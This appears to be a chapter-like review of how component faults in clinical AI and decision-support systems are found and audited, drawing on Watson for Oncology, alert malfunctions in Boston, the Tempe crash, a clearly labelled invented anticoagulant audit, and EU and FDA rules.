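Some designs try to protect minority views. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) adds an agent that challenges early agreement, and it describes a case in which this agent, acting as a kidney specialist, led the moderator to the correct answer. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), an agent acting as the attending physician resolves disputed diagnoses by comparing the evidence on each side. It can overrule the majority, but it steps in only when there is a dispute. The panel in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a similar gap. It accepts any diagnosis that 75% of the specialists share and calls on a judge only when fewer agree, so the judge never reviews a case in which three of four specialists make the same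 mistake.

If the trace contains every agent's first opinion, a developer can compare several of these rules without running the panel again. The developer can apply a majority vote and a weighted vote to those opinions, then compare both results with the panel's actual decision on cases with known answers. The comparison should include how often each rule replaces a right answer with a wrong one, since a dissenting agent can also cause that error. The first opinions also show how many cases had a correct minority, which the developer needs to calculate how often the panel suppresses one.

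## What deployed systems have shown

Some faults appear only after a hospital starts using a system, for instance when someone changes a drug code in a different program. Reports from real use can reveal these faults, but exam questions can't. How well the reports explain a failure depends on which records people kept. In some cases, investigators found the exact condition in a rule that kept the rule from working. In others, doctors complained about bad advice, and the cause is still partly a guess.

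### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM made an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train Watson to help treat cancer patients. By 2018 the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, covered 13 types of cancer and 230 hospitals used it, according to an IBM statement in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). (STAT is a medical news site.)

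*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, describes Watson for Oncology as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning. Its knowledge came mainly from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, which are standard in the United States, and from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. DeepQA learned its weights from thousands of quiz questions with known answers, but no comparable set exists for the best treatment of a cancer patient.

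Hospital staff entered details such as the stage of the cancer, laboratory results and earlier treatment. The system then classified treatments as "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended", according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The New York team updated its database every one to two months. For cases it didn't support, the system returned no treatment and gave the reason as out of scope, as reported in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a study of lung cancer patients in China. A bad recommendation could therefore start with missing patient data, misread data, an outdated entry in the knowledge base, or an error in sorting the treatments.

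### What agreement with a tumour board measures

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, which is how often the system agreed with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide together how to treat cancer patients. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), Somashekhar and colleagues compared the system's recommendations with a tumour board's for 638 breast cancers at Manipal Hospitals in India and found 93% agreement. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, calls this figure impressive.

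The board's decisions changed during the study. In IBM's account of an earlier version, the system agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions, which were up to two years old. After the board reviewed the cases again in light of current science, IBM reported 90% agreement. A second review is reasonable when treatments have changed, but a change in the doctors' opinions could explain the whole 17-point rise, even if the software's answers stayed the same.

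The definition of agreement was also loose. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reports that the 90% included treatments in either the "recommended" or the "for consideration" category. If a system lists ten treatments and puts six of them in those two categories, a board that picked one of the ten at random would agree with it 60% of the time.

Results for groups of patients are more informative, but the published ones are easy to misread. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports agreement of nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had, alongside an overall figure of 90%, which is higher than any average of the two could be. The two figures fit the original comparison, whose overall agreement was 73%, if about one in five patients had cancer that had spread.

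Agreement varied even more between studies, from 23.2% to 95.83% across the 26 in the systematic review. It was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and in places where the recommended drugs were hard to get. In those places, the system may have recommended the best drug while the board chose the best one available. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy*, from China, lists other reasons for disagreement that have little to do with the software's reasoning, including patients' preferences and other illnesses.

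A concordance study cannot locate an error because it records only the two final choices. If the system and the board agreed on 93% of 638 cases, they disagreed on about 45. In each of those, the system or the board may have been wrong, or both treatments may have been acceptable. The other 593 may also contain errors. Both sides relied partly on the same guidelines, so they could share a mistake, and the system could have misread a patient's record but still recommended the same treatment.

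To trace a disagreement, an auditor would need four records for the case:

- the patient data as staff entered them and as the software interpreted them
- the version of the knowledge base in use that day
- every treatment the system considered, with its score and category
- the board's reasons, including cost, availability and the patient's wishes

Disagreements between Watson for Oncology and doctors would also show where the system was useful. Vincent The, whose Dutch company was helping to introduce it in hospitals, told STAT that he wanted a system that would challenge doctors' thinking. Concordance studies measure how often the system agrees with doctors, so they count every such challenge as a failure.

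### What IBM's own staff found

STAT obtained parts of two presentations that Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division, gave to colleagues in June and July 2017. Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified several unsafe and incorrect recommendations. He also said IBM had designed the concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

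Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians. Some of the resulting recommendations differed from national guidelines. In 2018, a senior IBM executive was still telling audiences that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patient data. An auditor who believed this would have looked for errors in hospital records that were never used in training.

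Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases, saying that developers had started with historical patients in 2014, but that old cases do not always reflect the newest treatments and invented ones can cover more options. This argument is reasonable if the invented patients resemble real ones, which IBM could have tested. The size and origin of the training set are documented, and it is plausible that they caused the bad recommendations, but this is an inference because STAT describes no experiment in which IBM changed the training cases and reran the same patients.

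For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the system proposed chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this was a test and that no real patient received the advice, and the documents mention no harm to patients. The cause of the recommendation remains unknown. The bleeding may have been missing from the input data, the knowledge base may have lacked the warning, or the scoring step may have given the warning too little weight. Each of these faults needs a different repair. An auditor with a trace could distinguish them in minutes by checking first whether the bleeding was in the input and then whether any rule responded to it.

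### The Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which they announced in October 2013. It was meant to apply Watson to the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016, after it had cost more than $62.1 million.

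The University of Texas System audited MD Anderson's IBM Watson project, but the audit is weak evidence about the software. Its full title, given in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, describes it as a review of procurement procedures. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules, which doesn't show whether the software was good.

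*Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* (Simon, DiNardo and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence about the components. Chin, who led the project, co-wrote the paper. The system summarised the patient's history, recommended treatments and advised on managing them. Simon and colleagues evaluated the extraction of facts from medical records separately from the recommendations, which no concordance study can do.

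For approved treatments, the system's recommendations had a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 88%, so it missed almost no suitable treatments, but about one in eight of its suggestions was unsuitable. For clinical trials, recall was 97.9% and precision was 96.9%.

These figures are excellent, but a recommendation that fits the summary can still be wrong for the patient if the summary contains extraction errors. Replacing the summaries with clinician-corrected ones, a test called oracle substitution, would show how much those errors affect the recommendations.

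### A reminder that failed for three years

The best-documented faults come from much simpler software, clinical decision support systems, which apply rules to a patient's record and remind or warn the doctor. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own record system, so the researchers could read the source code, study the logs and interview the developers.

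One reminder concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The system suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule recognised the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 someone changed the code to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

At first this had no effect. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have been due for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and others started it under the new one.

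Wright discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration for a comparison of record systems. The hospital's team found the outdated code and corrected the rule the next day.

To estimate how many reminders were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the days when the reminder worked properly, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 reminders for the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. None were missing in the first year of that period, which lasted three years and three months, so the shortfall afterwards must have averaged roughly 40%. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same reminder can appear many times for one patient, and a doctor may order the test without any reminder.

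Testing each component separately would have found nothing wrong. The drug list contained a valid code for amiodarone, and the rule correctly searched for the code it had, but the two codes did not match. Even a test of the whole system could have missed the fault if it used stored test patients from before November 2009, because their records would still have contained code 40. To catch the fault, the test had to use a patient whose prescription was entered after the change and dated at least a year back.

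### Silent and noisy faults

After this discovery, the researchers plotted how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared and examined the graphs by eye. The table shows all four malfunctions.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A new drug code that the rule didn't contain | 9,774 alerts missing in over three years | A failed demonstration |
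| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two conditions added to the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 missing in 850 days | The graphs |
| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade that changed how the program handled variables | 859,182 too many in a few days | Complaints from users |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | A drug classification service that listed no such drugs after a restart | 69,592 too many in 19 days | Complaints from users |

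Users quickly noticed the faults that caused inappropriate alerts. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Users also began reporting unnecessary aspirin alerts almost immediately, but the teams still needed several weeks to trace them to the classification service. The alert rule correctly suggested aspirin for patients who weren't taking it or a similar drug, but the service had wrongly reported that no patients were taking one.

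Poor records made the failure of the lead-test alert hard to trace. Staff had to document every rule change in a separate database, but it listed no change to this rule since 2006. The researchers then found a little-known automatic log in the source code. It showed that someone had edited the rule around the time it stopped working, but a software error had made the order and dates of the edits impossible to recover. Finally, the researchers restored backup tapes from before and after the failure and compared the two versions of the rule.

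The later version had two extra conditions, one on the child's sex and one on whether the child smoked. Nobody had specified which values should match, so both conditions were always false and the alert never appeared. Someone removed them about two years later, again without documenting it. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule, but they couldn't confirm this. A daily record of the system's recommendations would have shown when the fault began, but identifying the fault required a copy of the rule.

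Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions after a software upgrade, and the same number after a change to codes or data fields. Users had reported faults at 24 of the hospitals, while routine testing had found them at only nine. None of the 29 was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached a doctor.

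The survey went to a mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer, so it can't show how common the problem is nationally. It probably also undercounts silent faults, since hospitals that rely on complaints will rarely hear about an alert that fails to appear. Still, the patterns seem to be general, since Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar ones across organisations and record systems, including problems with changed codes and upgrades. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases that involved the way a patient takes a drug. A rule meant for tablets might also respond to a skin cream with the same ingredient. Some of the nine faults produced false alerts and others suppressed necessary ones.

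### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had a far more complete trace when it investigated the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the outputs of Uber's automated test car, in places to a tenth of a second. The system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling on "bicycle", with one more brief change to "other". After each change, the component that predicted her path ignored her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It didn't place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The braking logic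 then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. Even without the delay, the car couldn't have stopped in time, because it needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at the system's maximum braking and had about 22 left. The system had reported no sensor or system failure. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The trace explains why the car didn't brake in time, but investigators also needed evidence about people and the company to decide who should have prevented the death.

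### Monitoring a system after release

A RAG system can also develop a silent fault. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, a workshop presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe one whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. It ran for 11 days before anyone noticed, and every check on the individual components passed throughout. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

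F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If recall had stayed at 0.82, for example, precision must have fallen to 0.46.

Paul and Nandy present this as a real event but don't identify the operator, the date or any incident report. They say they analysed 150 incidents from open-source projects and anonymous companies, but not whether this was one of them. It may be a real incident or an illustration based on several, and nothing in the presentation links it to medicine. It is best treated as a description of a plausible fault, and it doesn't show how often such faults occur.

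The mechanism is realistic. The search step represents the query and each passage as an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Many systems normalise the embeddings by scaling every arrow to length 1, so that the similarity score depends only on direction. In Paul and Nandy's account, a rebuild of the search index changed this normalisation. Suppose a relevant passage used to score 0.9 and an irrelevant one 0.5. If the rebuilt index leaves out the scaling, each score is multiplied by the length of the passage's arrow. With lengths of 1 and 2, the scores become 0.9 and 1.0, and the irrelevant passage now ranks first. The search still returns the usual number of passages in the usual time, and the language model writes a confident answer from them.

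Paul and Nandy go too far when they conclude that such systems fail "at boundaries between components, not within them". Their own list of failure types includes retrieval failures and generation failures. The checks they criticise measured only speed and error rates, which can show that a component is running but not that its output is right. A component check that compared the retrieved passages with the ones that known questions should return would have failed on the first day.

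Such a check can be small. Suppose the operators run 50 questions with known answers every night, and treat the fall in F1 as a fall in the share of right answers from 82% to 59%. If they raise an alarm whenever the system gets 33 or fewer right, a healthy system would trigger a false alarm about once in 200 nights. The faulty system would have a nearly 90% chance of triggering it on the first night.

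The table compares how three kinds of check would perform on this fault and on three of the faults in Boston. Nobody ran these checks at the time, so the results are inferred from the published descriptions.

| Check | Amiodarone code | Lead-test rule | Drug classification service | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is every component running? | No warning | No warning | Probably no warning | No warning |
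| Has the number of outputs changed? | Late warning | Warning | Warning | No warning |
| Do newly entered test cases get the right result? | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |

Counting outputs takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which outputs are correct, but it works best for sudden changes. Wright and colleagues estimated how many amiodarone reminders were missing by using a model fitted to days they already knew were normal. That information isn't available during live monitoring. If a monitor's baseline came from the most recent months, it could absorb the slow decline, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

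To catch some faults before they reach patients, Wright and colleagues recommend that software show which rules use a drug code before anyone changes it. They also recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones after every change, having someone other than the author test each rule, and monitoring outside services. A hospital that buys its software may need the supplier's help with these steps. The researchers in Boston needed backup tapes to explain one alert, even though they had the source code.

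For systems with language models, Paul and Nandy propose checks on what passes between components. A typed interface requires data to arrive in a declared format, and a semantic validator tests whether the content makes sense. They credit typed interfaces with reducing failures at boundaries by 92%, and semantic validators with catching 81% of the silent ones. But an ordinary typed interface would probably accept the faulty embeddings, because normalised and unnormalised lists of numbers have the same format. The developers would have to require a length of 1 in the declared format, and they would do that only if they had already thought of this fault.

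Paul and Nandy also report that systems with at least three kinds of safeguard recovered from failures 71% faster than systems with unstructured monitoring, while no single safeguard sped up recovery by more than 40%. Their evidence comes from faults injected into one six-component system and from comparisons between matched groups of incidents. In the comparisons, teams that install several safeguards may also have more staff and better logs, which would themselves speed up repairs.

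Hospitals cannot yet tell from such figures how often a medical assistant will develop a silent fault. Kim and colleagues used a fixed set of questions for their expert marking, as did Zhu and colleagues for their audit of agent panels, so neither team could observe what happens when a supplier rebuilds an index or replaces a model. A hospital can start to measure this by running the same test cases before and after every such change and storing the retrieved passages along with the answers. This requires the supplier to announce the changes and make the passages available.

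## Audit procedures and legal duties

To decide what to do about a faulty component, a hospital needs to know which patients the fault could harm, whether staff would notice it, who can repair it and when to stop using the system. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for answering these questions, adapted from a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for organisations auditing their own AI. The procedure is for both developers, who can change a system, and hospitals, which usually can only change how they use it.

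Their definition of an error suits component-level audits. It includes correct outputs that the system clearly reached through a flawed process, because the same process is likely to produce wrong outputs later.

### The steps of the audit

1. Scoping. The auditor writes down the intended use (which patients, which users, which setting) and the intended impact on care, and names any event so serious that it should never happen.
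2. Mapping. The auditor traces the data through the system, and the clinical work before and after it, and lists what could go wrong at each point and what would follow.
3. Collecting artifacts. These are the materials the audit needs, such as descriptions of the datasets, a data-flow diagram, earlier test results and a way to run the model. If a system has several components, Liu and colleagues ask for artifacts from each one.
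4. Testing. The auditor reads the known errors one by one, compares groups of patients, and alters inputs to simulate the worst cases.
5. Reflection. The auditor compares the results with the intended use and recommends whether to continue.

Comparing a model's performance across groups can reveal flaws in how it reaches its answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it performed worse on those without a drain, who needed it most.

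Such comparisons also produce false leads. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to differ even if the system works equally well for all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore treat these results as tentative until a larger sample confirms them.

After the audit, a developer can retrain the model on more cases of the kind it gets wrong, change the threshold for a positive result, or narrow the intended use. A hospital can add a human check, exclude some patients or withdraw the system. It can also agree in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which staff immediately stop using the system. The auditor then writes a report and plans the next audit. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors even when someone caught them in time, since another hospital may lack the same safeguard.

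### Ranking failures before they happen

For the mapping step, Liu and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions, so it will produce the same kind of error repeatedly. The auditor gives each failure mode three ranks: how severe its effects would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect before it did harm. The ranks combine into a risk priority number, usually by multiplication:

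risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result depends heavily on the scale. In the hip fracture audit described below, the auditors ranked severity from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Multiplying the two ranks gives a rare failure that could kill a patient a score of 4, the same as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues use the number only to decide what to examine first, and warn against reading it as a measure of safety or setting a threshold for acceptable risk. Even when deciding what to examine first, an auditor would do well to include every failure of the highest severity, whatever its number.

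The method also depends on who applies it. Liu and colleagues note that its results can be hard to reproduce and that the list of failures may be incomplete. For example, the Boston hospital's team would have needed unusual foresight to list a change to the code for amiodarone as a failure mode.

### A published audit of hip fracture detection

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of this kind for a system that detects fractures near the top of the thigh bone on X-rays. The system was meant to get patients admitted and operated on sooner. The auditors left detection ranks out of the risk priority number because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so the ranks would have been nearly identical.

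When the auditors reviewed the errors one by one, they found many hips with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The dataset had no label for such abnormalities, so the auditors labelled every hip that had one. The system was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall.

The overall error rate of 2.5% could easily hide this, because the group must have been small. Half of the group's cases were errors, so if it had made up more than 5% of all cases, its errors alone would have pushed the overall rate above 2.5%. If it made up 1% of cases, it accounted for a fifth of the errors.

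The auditors recommended monitoring false alarms in deformed hips more closely and, if these proved to be a failure mode, excluding such patients from the intended use. Liu and colleagues point out that an exclusion can create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. The finding also identifies a group of patients, which is enough for a hospital to send their X-rays to a radiologist, but a developer would still have to find out which component fails on them.

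### An invented audit of anticoagulant doses

Anticoagulants are drugs that prevent blood clots. Too much can cause serious bleeding, and too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke. Suppose a hospital wants to audit a system that recommends a full dose, a half dose or no dose. (The system, its dosing rules and all the numbers are invented.)

The system has four components. Record extraction, which uses a language model, finds the patient's age, weight, latest kidney test, medicines and any recent bleeding. Guideline retrieval searches for dosing advice for such a patient. An interaction checker, which the hospital rents from another company, looks for dangerous combinations with the patient's other medicines and takes kidney function into account. The merger, a second language model, reads all three results and recommends a dose to the doctor.

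The scope is adults who start treatment at an outpatient clinic, not emergencies. A patient who is already bleeding should never get a full dose. The next table summarizes the audit for each component.

| Component | Record to keep | Test | Failure that matters most | Withhold the recommendation if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record extraction | Each value with its unit, date and place in the record | Clinicians extract the same values from 300 records | An old kidney result passes as the latest | The kidney result is missing or over 90 days old, or there are signs of bleeding |
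| Guideline retrieval | The query, the passages, and the guideline's version and date | Fixed cases for which experts have chosen the right passage | The passage comes from a withdrawn guideline or concerns other patients | No passage from the current guideline covers the patient |
| Interaction checker | The data sent, the full reply and the database version | Known dangerous and safe pairs, including brand names and new drug codes | A medicine it doesn't recognise gets the same reply as a safe one | It fails to recognise a medicine or doesn't reply |
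| Merger | All inputs, the doses it considered, its answer and the model version | Correct inputs from clinicians, then small changes to them | It overlooks a warning or a kidney limit | Its dose breaks a guideline limit, or repeated runs disagree |

The auditor ranks the four failures from 1 to 4 on each scale to decide where to start. A detection rank of 4 means staff would almost never notice the failure.

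| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old kidney result | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Unrecognised medicine | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Overlooked warning | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Withdrawn guideline | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The unrecognised medicine and the overlooked warning are equally severe and equally common. The unrecognised medicine ranks much higher because the doctor sees nothing unusual on the screen, whereas an overlooked warning still appears there.

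Auditors test the merger by first giving it correct inputs, so that mistakes from the other components don't affect the result. They then change an input and check whether the recommendation changes as it should. For example, if the guideline halves the dose when kidney function falls below 30, lowering the value from 35 to 25 should halve the recommended dose.

Even if extraction handles all 300 records correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean one error a day in a hospital that treats 100 such patients a day. The auditor should therefore add difficult records, such as those with several kidney results from different laboratories.

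Withholding a recommendation also has a drawback, because doctors then have to work out the dose themselves. If each of the four conditions in the last column of the first table applied to 5% of patients, independently of the others, the system would give no recommendation for about 19% of patients. Some doctors might press for looser conditions as a result. The auditor should report how often each condition applies and how often the withheld dose would have been wrong.

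These conditions apply to single patients, but a hard stop switches off the whole system. Suppose pharmacists check 100 random recommendations a week, and the hospital switches the system off if five or more doses are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, chance alone would trigger the stop about once in 290 weeks. If the rate rose to 8%, the first weekly check would have a 91% chance of triggering it.

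### Errors that build up along the chain

A patient in the invented system had a kidney function of 55 in January and 26 in June. Extraction returns the January value. Guideline retrieval uses 55 in its query and finds the advice for a full dose. The interaction checker warns about one of the patient's heart drugs only when kidney function is below 40, so it returns no warning. The merger recommends a full dose. Three of the four components handle their inputs correctly. The doctor sees two reasons for the dose that seem separate but rest on the same outdated number.

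The 90-day condition would catch this error if extraction passed on the January date, but not if it attached the June date to the January value. A safeguard that takes the latest result directly from the laboratory's database would work in both cases because it doesn't depend on extraction.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Neumann and Singh argue that current audits tend to miss cascades, their term for the accumulated interactions between components. Audits of a model or a single component usually leave everything else unchanged, so they can't show what happens when components are combined. Audits of the finished application may detect the effect but often can't show where it came from.

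Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. Each step is understandable given the one before it, but the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress.

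Neumann and Singh identify three reasons why cascades are hard to audit. The components' effects can blend so that nobody can separate them. Each company sees only the components it manages. The chain may also change from one request to the next, particularly when AI agents choose their own tools. What counts as one component also depends on the observer. The hospital sees a single interaction checker, while its supplier sees a name matcher, a database and a set of rules.

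They propose research on how to track changes to data at each handover, test the system in different configurations, and check whether safety components still work when other parts change. They also want the people who configure, use or are affected by a system to take part in its audits. Because publishing a system's safety instructions could help someone get around them, they suggest disclosing some details only selectively.

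The paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how often cascades cause harm. The captioning and clinical experiments described earlier are better evidence that components can interact badly. Because the number of possible configurations grows quickly, an auditor of the anticoagulant system could start with its five direct links. Three run from extraction to each of the other components, and two run to the merger from retrieval and the interaction checker. For each link, the auditor would insert a typical mistake and see whether the receiving component corrects it, passes it on or makes it worse.

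### Components that belong to someone else

The hospital can't inspect the interaction checker's code. Liu and colleagues think an auditor can get most of the benefit of doing so by submitting new cases and reading the results, and they want developers to provide a way to do this. They give low priority to obtaining the training data, since errors on those data often have little to do with errors in use. A description of how the developer collected and labelled the data is easier to share and can help an auditor identify patient groups that the data under-represent.

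Testing from outside can show that the checker misses a dangerous combination, but often can't show why. The supplier's database may lack the interaction, or its name matcher may have failed to recognise a brand name. To test for a name-matching failure, the hospital can send the same medicine under its generic name. If the warning then appears, the name matcher is the likely cause.

Rerunning the same cases before and after an update works only if the supplier announces the update. Without an announcement, the hospital could send the same 200 medicine lists every night and compare the replies. If an update changed the replies for 1% of all lists, a random sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one affected list. A rarer change could easily go unnoticed, so the sample should contain the combinations of medicines that would do the most harm if the checker missed them.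 With a language model, the hospital would also have to send each list several times to distinguish an update from ordinary variation in the replies.

A contract can prevent much of this work. For the anticoagulant audit, the most useful terms would require the supplier to:

- include a version number in every reply
- announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for comparison
- return a different reply for "not recognised" than for "no interaction"
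- let the hospital store the replies and run its own tests

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation, logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, though none of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

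| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The anticoagulant system would probably fall in the second row if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

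The Act applies these duties to the high-risk system. Conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the requirements, also concerns the system. Neither requires testing each component separately. Documentation and logs could still help a component-level audit, but only if they include intermediate results. A log containing only the recommended dose would not show that extraction had used the January kidney test.

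Components matter when deciding which AI systems are high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely to assist users or make work more efficient don't qualify. If the four components were separate AI products inside a larger medical device, the interaction checker would be a clear candidate for a safety component. The record extraction supplier could describe its product as a convenience, even though its errors rank highest in the invented audit. The distinction would matter less if the whole system were a medical device.

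Silent updates could also bring an older system under the high-risk rules. Apart from the special rule for public authorities, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The article on this transition doesn't define a significant change, so it leaves open whether a new language model in the merger would count. The amendments also make breaches of two paragraphs of Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, punishable by fines.

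The duties for medical software may still change before 2028. The European Parliament and Council authorized the Commission to limit individual requirements where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules.

### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

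1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment, such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

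For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and the data behind it in plain language, and report the results of validation studies. The output should also show the professional which inputs are missing, corrupted or unexpected. Developers may use other approaches if they also allow an independent review.

The FDA illustrates this with two examples of software that ranks treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer software is not a device, because it identifies the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient and explains the ranking. The depression software is a device, because it withholds the full reports and doesn't show which studies match.

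The anticoagulant system could meet the first two criteria, since a single kidney result counts as medical information. The third is less certain because the system recommends one dose instead of offering a list. Under the FDA's reading, software that outputs a specific treatment fails this criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An emergency version would fail the fourth criterion, because a doctor would be unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which is stronger under time pressure.

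The FDA judges each software function separately. A function is something the software does for its user, and it may involve one component or several. Notifications about drug interactions, for example, can fall outside the device rules when judged on their own. The guidance doesn't recommend testing each component separately, and the validation studies it describes concern the algorithm or its recommendations. It also doesn't cover the requirements for software that is a device, so it can't show what tests the anticoagulant system would need if the FDA classed it as one.

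A doctor who reviews the basis for a recommendation can catch some component errors. If the screen shows "kidney function 55, January", the doctor may remember the June test. But the doctor can't see a guideline passage that the search missed, or a medicine that extraction left off the list, unless the software reports the gap. Doctors also see one patient at a time, so if the extraction component uses old kidney results for 1% of patients, a doctor who notices one case may take it for an occasional slip.
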